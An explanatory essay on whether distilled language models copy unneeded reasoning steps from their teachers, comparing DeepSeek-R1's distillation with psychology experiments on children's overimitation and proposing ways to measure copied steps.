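# Do Distilled Language Models Copy Useless Steps from Their Teachers' Reasoning?

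## How reasoning is distilled, and the puzzle-box experiment

Reasoning distillation trains one language model, usually a small one, on the written reasoning of a stronger one. That reasoning often contains steps the solution does not need, such as rechecking a sum that was right the first time. The question is whether the small model copies those steps merely because the stronger model wrote them, much as young children who watch an adult open a puzzle box copy actions that plainly do nothing.

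Psychologists call the children's habit overimitation. Distillation researchers do not appear to use the term, so the parallel is an inference from two separate bodies of work. The parallel depends on how distillation training works and on exactly what the children did.

### Training on another model's reasoning

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws the next token from those probabilities. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. This working is called its trace, or chain of thought, and a step is one sentence or computation within it. In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model.

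Most reasoning distillation works by supervised fine-tuning: further training of an existing model that raises the probability of each token in a given example text. A number called the loss measures how far the student still is from the example. Take a problem x and a teacher's text y, made up of the trace and then the answer, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The loss on this example is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

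where the sum runs over all the tokens of y, and p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the problem and everything the teacher wrote up to that point. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, one at 0.5 adds 0.7, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Training changes the student's parameters so as to bring the total down.

Each token contributes one term to this formula, and every term has the same weight, whether the token belongs to the equation that settles the problem or to a stray remark. If the equation takes ten tokens and a sentence doubting it takes twenty, the sentence contributes twice as many terms as the equation.

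Tokens with equal weight do not have quite equal influence, though. Training adjusts a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the student gives that token. A token the student already predicts with near certainty therefore changes very little, while an unfamiliar habit of the teacher's produces large corrections at first. On average, the corrections cancel out once the student's probabilities match the teacher's frequencies. For example, if the teacher writes "wait" one time in five at a certain kind of juncture, a student that fits the data perfectly will give "wait" a probability of one fifth there, whether or not the word helped the teacher. Some researchers argue from this that students pick up the form of reasoning without its function. The formula alone does not establish that, since it raises the probability of the useful tokens too.

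*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes the usual method in two stages. The teacher first writes a trace and an answer for each problem in a collection with known answers, and the developers keep only the examples in which the teacher's answer is correct. The student then trains on these examples with the loss given above. Because the filter checks only final answers, it keeps a trace with two dead ends and a re-check of a correct result if the final answer is right, but discards a short trace with a mistake in its last line that makes the answer wrong.

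In this recipe, the student trains on text sampled from the teacher, not on the teacher's full set of probabilities. Kajitsuka and colleagues say this is the dominant form of the method because proprietary models often do not expose their probabilities, and because models from different families split text into tokens differently, so their probabilities do not line up.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own traces, and the teacher supplies only the probability it would have given to each token the student chose. Training then lowers, on average over the student's texts, the sum Σₜ [log p_student(yₜ) − log p_teacher(yₜ)], in which both probabilities depend on the problem and on the tokens so far. A token raises this sum if the student gives it a high probability and the teacher gives it a low one. The student is thus corrected in the situations it brings about, including those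 that follow its own mistakes, whereas supervised fine-tuning only continues from the teacher's words. The method requires access to the teacher's probabilities. It is a limited safeguard against copying unneeded steps. The student has no teacher's trace to reproduce, but a teacher inclined to write "wait" after an equation will give the word a high probability there, and training will move the student towards it, provided the student writes the word at least occasionally.

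### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The most familiar example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the six smaller models the company distilled from it. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes them all in unusual detail.

The teacher's style of reasoning came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever was rewarded. For a forerunner called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the reward depended on a correct final answer and on placing the reasoning between the prescribed tags, but not on the content of the reasoning. The team counted ten words that signal hesitation or checking, among them "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that their frequency rose five- to sevenfold over the training run. "Wait" was almost absent early on and surged after step 8,000. Because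 training rewarded correct answers, the increase is some evidence that these words, or the checks that follow them, helped the model, though only weak evidence, since the same process can also preserve habits that merely do no harm. Part of the tone is also deliberate, because DeepSeek-R1 trained on thousands of examples written in a conversational style before its own reinforcement learning.

The students' training set held 804,745 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, mostly mathematics and code, and the rest covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. The average mathematics example ran to 6,094 tokens. For the reasoning problems, the teacher was an intermediate checkpoint, a state of the model saved partway through training, and not the finished DeepSeek-R1. The team drew several responses to each problem and kept only the correct ones. It also discarded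 traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because they were hard to read. Neither filter removes unneeded steps, meaning steps that the correct solution does not require.

Two of the company's published examples contain such steps. In one, the problem is to find the whole number n for which the minimum of a certain sum is also a whole number. The trace begins with a geometric picture of a path to the point (17, n²). The straight line to that point has length √(n⁴ + 289), which is the minimum the problem requires. But the trace leaves the picture unfinished and derives the same expression by calculus. After "Wait, that seems too simplified", it goes back over the derivation in a numbered list and finds no error. Only then does it factor 289 and arrive at n = 12. In the other example, the task is to write a very small program that stores words with their definitions.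 The trace covers capital letters, quotation marks and empty strings in turn, but none of these changes the code. A reader can fairly call several of these steps unneeded, but reading the trace cannot show whether they helped the model that wrote them.

DeepSeek trained six students on this material. The paper and DeepSeek's model card agree on where each of them started:

| Student | Starting checkpoint |
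|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |

Qwen models come from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta, and the number before the B is the parameter count in billions. Five of the six students began as base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. The sixth and largest began as an instruction-tuned model. The two smallest began as versions specialised in mathematics.

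These starting points matter because a habit counts as copied only if the student shows it more often after distillation than before, and a starting checkpoint may already have been trained on reasoning traces. To rule this out in one of its reinforcement learning experiments, DeepSeek's team used an older model, Qwen2-Math-7B, which dates from before the first commercial reasoning model.

The students went through the training set two or three times and had no reinforcement learning afterwards, so whatever distillation added to their reasoning came from imitation. Their accuracy improved a lot. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, the smallest student solved 28.9 percent of the problems, against 9.3 percent for GPT-4o, a far larger OpenAI model that does not write long traces. The Qwen student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent, while the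 same base model solved 47.0 percent after large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher. Something in the copied traces clearly helps, which makes it harder to conclude that any one kind of step does not.

Distillation does not always improve the student. Kajitsuka and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on teachers' solutions to competition mathematics. Most of these students then did worse on five mathematics benchmarks than before. Most improved on 15 other reasoning tasks, which were chosen because the teachers far outperformed the students on them. These results may differ from DeepSeek's partly because most of DeepSeek's students had no instruction training to lose, and partly because DeepSeek used a far larger dataset.

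There is only indirect evidence of how common distillation is in 2026. DeepSeek's licence expressly allows others to use the R1 models for distillation. Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B* is an open replication of one of the six students, starting from a variant of the same Qwen checkpoint. Kajitsuka and colleagues write for practitioners who have already decided to distill and are choosing a teacher. This evidence suggests that distillation is routine among people who build on openly available models, but it gives little indication of how the large closed laboratories train theirs.

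### The puzzle box

The comparison comes from an experiment by Horner and Whiten (2005), *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, which tested whether a learner copies less when it can see how a device works. They built two plastic boxes that were identical except that one was opaque and the other transparent. Each box had a hole in the top behind a bolt and a hole in the front behind a small door. The front hole led to a tube with a reward at the bottom. A tool pushed into the top hole hit a barrier and could not reach the reward. The tube was opaque in both boxes, so even in the transparent one nobody could see the reward and simply reach for it.

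A demonstrator first tapped the bolt, removed it and pushed the tool into the top hole, none of which helped. She then opened the door, put the tool into the front hole and drew out the reward. Each learner watched this three times before the first attempt and once more before each of two further attempts, then repeated the whole procedure with the other box. Half the learners started with the opaque box and half with the clear one. Horner and Whiten measured copying as the share of tool insertions that went into the top hole.

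Twelve young chimpanzees took part at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. Among the six that began with the opaque box, the median share of useless insertions was 59 percent, and it fell to 6 percent when they moved on to the clear box. The six that began with the clear box had a median of zero, which rose only to 8 percent with the opaque box, a change too small to distinguish from chance. They seem to have retained what they learned from the clear box when they could no longer see inside. Two further tests made it more likely that the chimpanzees had understood the barrier. When they chose between two rakes, only one of which would catch a piece of food, they chose correctly in a median of 80 percent of trials. When a clear panel stood between one of the rakes and the food, the median was 75 percent. Guessing would have given 50 percent.

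The 16 children came from two Scottish nurseries and were between three and nearly five years old. In a pilot study, other children had told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying her. So in the main study she told the children they could do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and left the room while an inconspicuous camera recorded them. These changes made no visible difference. Children who began with the opaque box made 71 percent of their insertions into the useless hole, then 80 percent with the clear box. Those who began with the clear box made 75 percent of their insertions into the useless hole, then 80 percent with the opaque box. The children also almost always removed the bolt by the method they had seen, pushing or dragging.

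These percentages are medians over groups of six or eight, so their exact values deserve little weight. The children also did not take the rake tests. Horner and Whiten relied on earlier research for the claim that children of this age understand enough about cause and effect to recognise the useless actions on the clear box. The main contrast has held up better than such small groups would suggest. Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues reviewed 54 studies in *‘Over-imitation’* and report that later experiments with apes, though fewer than those with children, gave results consistent with the first. They credit the term "overimitation" to Lyons, Young and Keil in 2007 and define it narrowly, as the imitation of actions that are perceivably unnecessary for the goal. By that definition the children overimitated with the clear box, where they could see the tool strike the barrier. Copying with the opaque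 box does not count, whether by children or by chimpanzees, because they could not see which actions mattered and so had good reason to copy them all.

A child who watches an adult do something strange three times in a laboratory may reasonably conclude that the adult wants it done that way. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) put a transparent puzzle box of the same design among the games in a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. An experimenter posing as a visitor waited until a real visitor was nearby, then slid out the bolt, poked the tool into the top hole, opened the front and took out a printed note. She laughed at the note, put everything back and walked away. The visitors who tried the box after her were aged 4 to 62, and all of them said afterwards that they had not known they were in an experiment.

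Of the 100 people who had seen the demonstration, 84 performed all or part of the useless sequence, compared with 18 of the 121 who had not seen it. Adults copied as much as children. Of the 84 who removed the bolt, 78 did it the way the supposed visitor had.

The comparison group shows how much useless poking people do unprompted, about 15 percent, and so how much of the 84 percent is due to the demonstration. However, the experimenters did not assign people to the two groups at random. They counted visitors who began to handle the box before the demonstration could start in the comparison group, so it may have held more than its share of impatient people. Both groups also include only those who got the note out. Such biases could shift the figures somewhat, but they could hardly produce a gap of nearly 70 points. Whiten and colleagues conclude that people copy useless actions even without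 a teacher or an audience. Psychologists disagree about why.

### From the box to the trace

The child at the puzzle box and the student model in training are both shown a sequence of steps that reaches its goal, with necessary and unnecessary steps mixed together and unlabeled. DeepSeek's filter makes the two cases more alike, because every reasoning trace it kept ends in a correct answer, just as every puzzle-box demonstration ended with the reward out of the box.

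The differences affect what could count as overimitation in a model. The children and the zoo visitors could see through the transparent wall that the tool hit the barrier. A student model has only the text, and whether it can tell from the text that a step contributes nothing will vary with the student and the problem. If it can't, its copying would resemble that of the chimpanzees with the opaque box, which is sensible when the copier doesn't know which steps matter. Identifying overimitation in a model therefore requires a substitute for the transparent wall, such as evidence that the student can solve the problem without the step.

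The loss in supervised fine-tuning also contains no term for a demonstrator's approval, so explanations of overimitation based on a wish to fit in have no obvious counterpart there.

The student also lacks the freedom the children had. Horner and Whiten told the children to do whatever they thought necessary, while in fine-tuning every departure from the teacher's habits raises the loss. The training method is therefore enough to explain why a student reproduces unneeded steps on the problems it trained on. It is still an open question whether the student keeps those steps on new problems, where it has no demonstration to follow. The equivalent test for a child would use a box built differently from the one in the demonstration, and neither experiment included one.

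## Why children copy useless actions, and how to test a model for the same

Psychologists explain overimitation in three main ways. Children may believe that the useless actions work. They may think the actions are the proper way to do things, or copy them to get along with the adult. Or they may copy whatever they see because copying usually works. Each explanation predicts that different conditions should stop the copying, so psychologists have designed many of their experiments to try to stop it. Most of these experiments can be adapted for language models, even though some of the explanations have no clear equivalent in a model.

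### Mistakes about cause

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) argued in *The hidden structure of overimitation* that a child who watches an adult handle an unfamiliar object automatically assumes every deliberate action is causally necessary. On this view, a child at the transparent box sees the barrier but still believes the bolt matters. A warning should then help little, because the child does not know which actions to leave out.

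An experimenter first taught 63 children aged three to five to spot useless actions. He took toy dinosaurs out of familiar containers and added pointless actions, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. The children had to say which actions he had needed, and he praised them when they were right. He then opened a new, largely transparent puzzle object, again mixing necessary and useless actions, and left the child alone with it. The children performed the useless actions far more often than a comparison group who had the same training but had not watched him open the object. Those who had done best in the training copied just as much as the rest.

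In a further experiment, the experimenter told 29 other children that he might do something "silly and extra" and that they should do only what they had to. The warning made no detectable difference. The copying also didn't depend on the children knowing they were in a study. When the first experiment was supposedly over, the experimenter pretended to be in a hurry and asked each child to check whether an assistant had put the toys back. The children copied about as much as before on two of the three puzzle objects. They copied less on the third, but still operated its useless mechanism four times as often as the comparison group.

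Physically separating the useless action from the useful one did stop the copying. Lyons and colleagues built an object in two halves, with one action on each half. Children copied the useless action when a connector joined the halves, but when the halves stood apart, they did not perform it detectably more often than children who had seen no demonstration. Even young infants expect that one object cannot move another without touching it, so a child could hardly believe that the action on the separate half helped. A child who copied for fun or to please the adult would have had no reason to stop. However, the comparison involved only 29 children, and if the connector made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that large about four times in a hundred.

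Other results don't fit this explanation well. Hoehl and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Nielsen, Kapitany and Elkins in which the adult performed the useless actions after the goal had been reached, and children still copied them at high rates. They also cite a 2015 study by McGuigan and Robertson, which found that children of similar age switched to the efficient method once the experiment was officially over, the opposite of what happened when the hurried experimenter asked for help.

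### Norms and belonging

In 2011, Kenward, Karlsson and Persson asked five-year-olds what they intended to do with such a box and why. Many planned to include the useless action but said they did not know why, although they could explain the useful one. A child with a firm false belief about the box should have been able to give a reason, unless the child could not put the belief into words. Kenward and colleagues proposed that children see the actions as a norm, something one ought to do. In later experiments summarised by Hoehl and colleagues, children protested when a puppet left out the useless action, and some called the omission wrong.

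Children's wish to get on with the adult can also explain much of the copying. Nielsen and Blank (2011) showed children two adults opening the same container, one with useless actions and one without. One adult then left, and the other handed the container to the child. Although all the children had just seen that the short method worked, they performed the useless actions if the adult who had demonstrated those actions stayed. They left the actions out if that adult had gone.

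Kenward's analysis covered only children who performed the useless action, so it could not compare them with children who did not. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014) made that comparison with 94 children aged five to eight. In one of its five very simple tasks, the demonstrator unclipped a box, tapped the lid twice with a finger, then lifted it and took out a toy duck. The experimenter told the children to get the duck out as quickly as they could. Across the five tasks, 62 percent of the children copied at least one useless action. Children who watched the demonstrator in person copied an average of 2.9 of the five useless actions, compared with 1.2 for those who watched her on video.

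Each child then rated the actions on a five-point scale from sensible to silly. Children rated the useless actions they had copied as sillier, relative to the useful ones, than the useless actions they had not copied. If false beliefs explained the copying, they should have rated the copied actions as less silly. The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the study had no group without a demonstration, so the result is better evidence against the false-belief explanation than for any particular social one. Marsh and colleagues suggest that children under five, the age group Lyons and colleagues tested, may copy mainly because they are mistaken about cause, and older children mainly for social reasons.

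Children copy useless actions much more often when the actions seem causally plausible, and social motives do not explain the difference. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021) estimated a 56 percent chance that a child would copy a useless action on the box itself, such as pressing a dead button, and a 10 percent chance for clapping or tapping a rod on the palm. If children copied in order to resemble the adult, clapping would do as well as pressing the button. Hoehl and colleagues point out in their review that most experiments in which children did copy actions unconnected to the box kept an adult in the room, so social pressure may make up for the missing causal plausibility.

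Support for the norm explanation also depends on the setting. Bach and Pauen (2026), in *Watch me*, had 160 four- and five-year-olds get a cookie out of a transparent jar with a screw lid. Normative instructions about how the task should be done increased copying in the laboratory with a stranger but had no effect at home with the child's caregiver.

### Copying first and sorting out later

Over and Carpenter (2013) describe a third explanation, which they attribute to Whiten and others. Children grow up among tools and customs whose workings they can't see, so it is useful to copy faithfully and drop the few useless actions later, through experience. Children could follow this rule of thumb without a false belief about the box or a wish to please. Whiten and colleagues see the zoo visitors' behaviour as consistent with this explanation.

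Schleihauf and Hoehl tested a refined version of the rule. They proposed that children first copy quickly and without reflection, and consider their reasons for copying only when an action clearly touches nothing or when they learn a second way to reach the goal. If so, children should at first copy even someone they have reason to dislike. Sixty-one children, mostly five years old, watched one experimenter tear up another's drawing and a third experimenter comfort the victim. Either the one who tore the drawing or the one who gave comfort then demonstrated four useless actions and one useful one on a transparent box, and the child took a turn alone. On average, children copied 1.6 of the four useless actions after the unkind demonstrator and 2.1 after the kind one, but the difference was not significant. Children who saw no demonstration performed 0.6.

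The other experimenter then showed the short way, and the two groups' average copying fell to 1.0 and 1.2. Schleihauf and Hoehl had predicted that children would stick more to the kind demonstrator's method, but the fall did not differ significantly between the groups. Only the group that had first watched the kind demonstrator stayed clearly above the level of children who saw no demonstration, though the two averages were so close that this is weak evidence of a difference between the groups.

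There is stronger evidence against the idea that children simply copy everything. Evans and colleagues (2018) varied how many demonstrators performed a useless action in front of children aged four to six. The children did not follow majorities that performed it, as they should have if they copied inflexibly. In *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’* (2018), six- and seven-year-olds copied more when the box was opaque and when they knew that the person showing the inefficient method had been taught it, while younger children showed no such pattern. Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues, in *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, go further and treat the copying as a sensible weighing of social and physical evidence.

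The evidence as a whole supports a mixture of explanations. Hoehl and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their review, and recent work has not settled how much each explanation contributes. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, argue that experiments differ so much in their tasks, rewards and scoring that some apparent effects may come from these differences.

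### What happens when children see the short way

The order of demonstrations matters a good deal. In *The role of social interaction and pedagogical cues* (Hoehl, Zettersten and colleagues, 2014), an adult first showed five-year-olds a long method that included useless actions. The children copied it whether or not the adult had spoken to them or looked at them. A second adult then showed them a short method. The children dropped the useless actions if this adult engaged with them. If the second adult ignored them, children who had learned the long method from a friendly adult kept using it, even when alone and free to do as they liked.

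Schleihauf, Graetz and colleagues (2018), in *Contrasting Social and Cognitive Accounts on Overimitation*, reversed the order. Children who saw the short way first performed none of the useless actions, fewer than children who had seen no demonstration. When a second adult then demonstrated the long way, they performed a few, but only about as many as children who had seen no demonstration. Children therefore seem less likely to perform useless actions if they learn the short way before the long way rather than after it.

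The same experiments show why Hoehl and colleagues insist in their review that the learner must be able to perceive that an action is useless. They concede that even a clear box does not guarantee this, because a child who knows about remote controls may suspect that a bolt acts at a distance. Showing the child that the task can be done without the action is better proof than using a clear box. Without either, copying is hard to interpret. For example, Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025), in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, found that 58 percent of children tapped a puzzle box with a stick after one adult had done so, and 49 percent did after two adults had demonstrated it together. But the box was wooden, and some of the children may have thought that the tap loosened something inside.

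### Three questions about a step

A step in a model's reasoning trace can be useless in three senses. It can be unneeded, which depends only on the problem. It can also be idle in the teacher or idle in the student. A step is idle in a model if removing it does not change how often that model answers correctly.

A step can be useless to the teacher but useful to the student, or the reverse. A large teacher may be able to multiply 17 by 24 without writing the product down, while a small student may need the written product to continue correctly. A teacher's check may catch mistakes because the teacher recalculates, while the student has only learned to write "let me check" and repeat the figure it already had.

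In the puzzle-box experiments, the bolt did nothing for the demonstrator or the child. The closest parallel is therefore a step that helps neither the teacher nor the student reach an answer, but that the student writes more often because of its training. A check that works for the teacher but not for the student is a different failure, more like a child who copies a plumber's tap on a pipe without listening to the sound.

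### Three measures

The measures below are working definitions for this comparison and do not come from the literature on children or on distillation.

Copying excess is the counterpart of the group that sees no demonstration. For a kind of step k, such as a repeated check,

C(k) = f_after(k) − f_before(k)

where f is the share of a model's traces that contain at least one step of that kind, after and before distillation. The problems must be new to the student. Schleihauf (2020) applies the same standard to children, and speaks of overimitation only when they perform an action more often after a demonstration than without one. The correction can be large. In Schleihauf and Hoehl's experiment, 35 of the 61 children who had seen the long method pushed a useless lever, which looks like plenty of copying until one learns that 14 of the 28 children without a demonstration pushed it too. The demonstration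 accounts for about 7 percentage points. For the useless button the counts were 45 of 61 and 3 of 28, so it accounts for about 63.

Marin and colleagues complain that common scoring schemes count a child who taps once the same as a child who taps five times. Scoring traces this way would also treat one check the same as twelve, so the average number of checks per trace is worth reporting too. Researchers should also count a step by what it computes, not by its wording. In a study by Lyons and colleagues, an experimenter turned a cage by an awkward handle, and 78 percent of the children who copied the useless turn found an easier grip, so they copied what he did to the cage but not his movements.

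Distillation also makes traces longer, so nearly every kind of step becomes more common. A stricter comparison would use a second student, trained on the same problems from traces that lack this one kind of step.

The step effect measures what a step does for the model that wrote it:

E(s) = A(c + s) − A(c)

Here c is the problem and the trace up to the step s, and A is the share of continuations that end in the right answer. The experimenter has the model finish the trace many times from just after the step, and many times from just before it. In the second case the model may write the missing step straight away, and its accuracy will then hardly change. The experimenter therefore has to resample any sentence that restates the step, to measure the model's accuracy without it.

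Because of chance variation, a measured effect of zero is compatible with a true effect of up to 11 percentage points in either direction when accuracy is about 80 percent and each version has 100 continuations. Narrowing that margin to 2 points takes about 3,100 continuations of each version. The test can therefore show that a step is idle only to within a stated margin. Averaging over many steps of the same kind reduces the number of continuations needed per step, but the effects of steps that help and steps that hurt may then cancel out.

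The third measure, the training effect, concerns the training data:

T(k) = A_with(k) − A_without(k)

These are the accuracies, on new problems, of two students that start from the same checkpoint. One trains on traces that include steps of kind k, and the other trains on the same traces with those steps removed. Both must train on the same number of tokens, but the second set of traces is shorter, so the experimenter has to make up the difference with more problems, extra passes over the same problems, or neutral text in place of the missing steps. Extra problems would themselves give the second student an advantage, so neutral text is usually the cleaner choice.

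The step effect and the training effect can differ. A driver who learned to park with a reversing camera may park badly when it fails, even though they would have parked just as well as they do with the camera if they had learned without one. Similarly, a student may do worse when a habitual step is missing, even though a student that never learned the step does as well as the first student does with it. The step effect is then positive and the training effect is zero. The training effect can instead be positive and the step effect zero if practice at checking improves a student's arithmetic in general, including in traces where it does not check.

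### A worked example

Take this problem:

A school buys 17 boxes of pencils and 9 boxes of chalk.
Each box of pencils holds 24 pencils.
How many pencils does the school buy?

The teacher's trace has three steps:

1. 17 × 24 = 408 pencils.
2. 17 + 9 = 26 boxes altogether.
3. Let me check: 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408.

The product is needed. The sum is unnecessary because nobody asked about boxes, and the check is unnecessary because the product was already right. Suppose a researcher distills a student on thousands of such traces, and the student then answers 88 percent of new problems of the same type correctly. The figures in the table are invented, and the last four rows are in percentage points.

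| | Product | Sum | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's traces with the step, before distillation | 95% | 4% | 6% |
| Student's traces with the step, after distillation | 97% | 31% | 78% |
| Copying excess | 2 | 27 | 72 |
| Step effect in the teacher | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Step effect in the student | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| Training effect | 36 | 0 | 5 |

Only the sum looks like overimitation, because the student picked it up from the teacher and it helps neither model. We still need to show that the student could tell the sum was unnecessary. Evidence that the student reliably solved such problems before distillation, when it almost never wrote the sum, would help. So would evidence that the student labels the sum as unnecessary when shown its own trace.

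The check has a much larger copying excess, but it is useful to the student, which multiplies less reliably than the teacher and catches some of its errors by checking. Removing the checks lowers the student's score by 8 points and leaves the teacher's unchanged. A researcher who only counted phrases such as "let me check" would mistake the check for the clearest case of empty copying. Shortening the training data by cutting steps the teacher barely needs can also hurt the student. The product has almost no effect on the teacher's score, yet a student trained without it would score 36 points lower.

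### What can mislead

Removing one step at a time can hide a step's usefulness if another step can replace it. In the example, removing the product lowers the student's score by 28 points and removing the check lowers it by 8. Suppose that removing both lowers it by 58 points, more than the sum of 36, because the student often uses the check to do the multiplication when the product is missing. In the extreme case of two identical checks, each appears useless as long as the other remains. Researchers therefore need to remove steps in groups as well as individually. A ten-step trace has more than a thousand possible groups, so in practice they would remove all the steps of one kind together.

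Deleting a step but keeping the text after it can also give misleading results. The later text may mention a result that no longer appears, and the student was probably never trained on a trace with such a gap. Its accuracy may fall because the text is strange, even if the step didn't matter. The deletion may also appear harmless even if the step was needed. If a later line says "so there are 408 pencils", the student can read the answer there, although it could not have written that line without the product.

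Having the model regenerate the rest avoids both problems, but resampling sentences can still make it write differently than it usually does. A useful control is to replace the step with a paraphrase. If accuracy also falls with the paraphrase, the editing caused the drop.

A shorter trace also leaves a model less room to compute. It does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so taking out a step of twenty tokens takes out twenty rounds of computation along with whatever the step said. Replacing the step with unrelated text of the same length separates the two:

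E(s) = [A(c + s) − A(c + r)] + [A(c + r) − A(c)]

where r is the replacement. The first bracket is the effect of the content and the second the effect of the length. Suppose that the student in the example gets 88 percent with the check, 82 with unrelated text in its place and 80 with nothing. Then 6 of the 8 points come from what the check contains and 2 from the room it takes up. The split is only as good as the replacement. Text that distracts the student will make the content look more valuable than it is, so it is worth trying several kinds.

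The choice of traces can also decide the result. A check is useful when there is a mistake to catch, so a researcher who removes checks only from traces in which the earlier work was correct will find that nearly all the checks are idle. A filter for correct answers, like DeepSeek's, also makes checks more likely to appear idle, because it leaves few traces in which an error went uncaught. Every step will appear idle on problems that the student always solves or never solves.

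### From the children's experiments to model tests

Most of the experiments with children have a workable counterpart:

| Experiment with children | Test with a student model |
|---|---|
| A comparison group sees no demonstration | Run the starting checkpoint on the same problems |
| The box is clear or opaque | Compare problems the starting checkpoint solves without the step with problems it does not |
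| The adult warns against "silly" actions | Tell the student to write only the steps it needs |
| The useless action is on a separate object | Add to the teacher's traces sums of numbers that do not occur in the problem |
| Children rate actions as sensible or silly | Ask the student to label the steps in its own traces |
| One of two demonstrators stays in the room | Train on a wordy and a brief teacher, each with its own label in the prompt, and test with each label |
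| Different numbers of adults perform the useless action | Vary the share of training traces that contain the step |
| The short way comes first or last | Train on short traces before the long ones, or after them |

Some of these tests are easier to interpret than others. A student that ignores the warning may be unable to tell which steps it needs, like the children Lyons and colleagues described, or it may just be bad at following instructions. Poor instruction-following is a serious possibility for students that began as base models, as most of DeepSeek's did, so the researcher should first confirm that the student follows simpler instructions about style. The labelling test is also hard to interpret. A student may call a step unnecessary because such steps usually are, without that judgement affecting what it writes.

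The tests that change the training data are the most informative, because the loss formula gives a definite prediction for them. A student that simply fits its data will write an unneeded step about as often as the training traces contain it. The children in Evans and colleagues' experiment did not copy unneeded actions in proportion to how often they saw them. A student that wrote the step on new problems much less often than its training data did would show some of the same selectivity.

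Changing the order of training can also show whether students copy differently from children. Supervised fine-tuning pulls a student towards its current training text, so a student trained on short traces and then on long ones should write long ones. In a study by Schleihauf, Graetz and colleagues, five-year-olds who saw the short way first kept using it after seeing the long way. If a student also kept to short traces after the second round of training, the loss could not explain it. The most likely reason would be that the student had learned from the first round which steps were unnecessary.

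## The view that students copy the form of reasoning without its function

On one view, distillation teaches a student to imitate the style of its teacher's reasoning but not to recognize when that reasoning is useful. The student writes long traces and checks its work because it is imitating examples in its training text, and it gains little from either. If so, many kinds of step should show a large copying excess and have a step effect close to zero in the student. The theoretical argument for this view is based on a difference between the reinforcement learning used to train the teacher and the fine-tuning used to train the student.

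### How training treats a useless step

Suppose a model writes a certain step with probability p at some point in its traces. The log-odds of the step, log(p/(1 − p)), rise as the step becomes more likely. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Training then changes the log-odds, on average, in proportion to

p(1 − p)E

where E is the step effect. In supervised fine-tuning, the average change is proportional to

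q − p

where q is the share of the training traces that contain the step at that point. The step effect does not appear in this second expression. Reinforcement learning makes a step more common if it helps and less common if it hurts, while fine-tuning moves the student towards the teacher's frequency in either case.

Reinforcement learning can separate useful steps from filler only because it compares successes with failures. Within a single successful attempt, it strengthens the filler along with the decisive step. Suppose a model tries a problem 100 times and writes that the problem is interesting in half of the attempts. If it is right 70 percent of the time with or without the remark, the effects on the remark cancel out, and it becomes neither more nor less common. Now suppose the model checks its result in half of the attempts, and checking raises its accuracy from 70 to 80 percent.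 It then succeeds 40 times with the check and 35 times without it, so the check becomes more common.

A student that trains only on the correct attempts sees 40 with the check and 35 without, so it learns to check 53 percent of the time. It learns to make the remark 50 percent of the time. The difference of about three percentage points is a weak signal that the check is useful. The failed attempts, which the filter for correct answers removes, would have made the signal stronger.

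Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, describe this as a problem of credit assignment, which means working out which steps deserve credit for a good result. They argue that a teacher's long trace survives reinforcement learning only because it helped the teacher reach a correct answer. The student, however, is corrected toward the teacher's text whether that text is an empty phrase or the step that settles the problem. The corrections vary in size, but not according to how useful the text is.

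One reply is that the student doesn't need to assign credit if the teacher's training has already done it. Steps that helped the teacher became more frequent in its traces, and the student copies those frequencies. This works as long as the same steps help both models and the teacher's traces contain few useless ones.

The teacher's traces may not be so clean. An online essay, *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, argues that reinforcement learning preserves text that happened to accompany reward. The first expression above supports this, because when E is zero, the average change is also zero, so nothing removes the step. A useful step can also become useless once the model has learned to do the same work without writing it down, and it will then tend to stay. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an analysis of DeepSeek-R1's traces, found that the model often goes through several rounds of checking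 after it has reached the correct answer.

A commenter on the essay objected that a length penalty would probably remove most of this text, and cited R1 as a model that reasons excessively because it was trained without one. If the penalty is c per token, the log-odds of a step of n tokens change in proportion to p(1 − p)(E − cn), which is negative for any idle step. The essay's argument therefore applies mainly to teachers trained without a length penalty.

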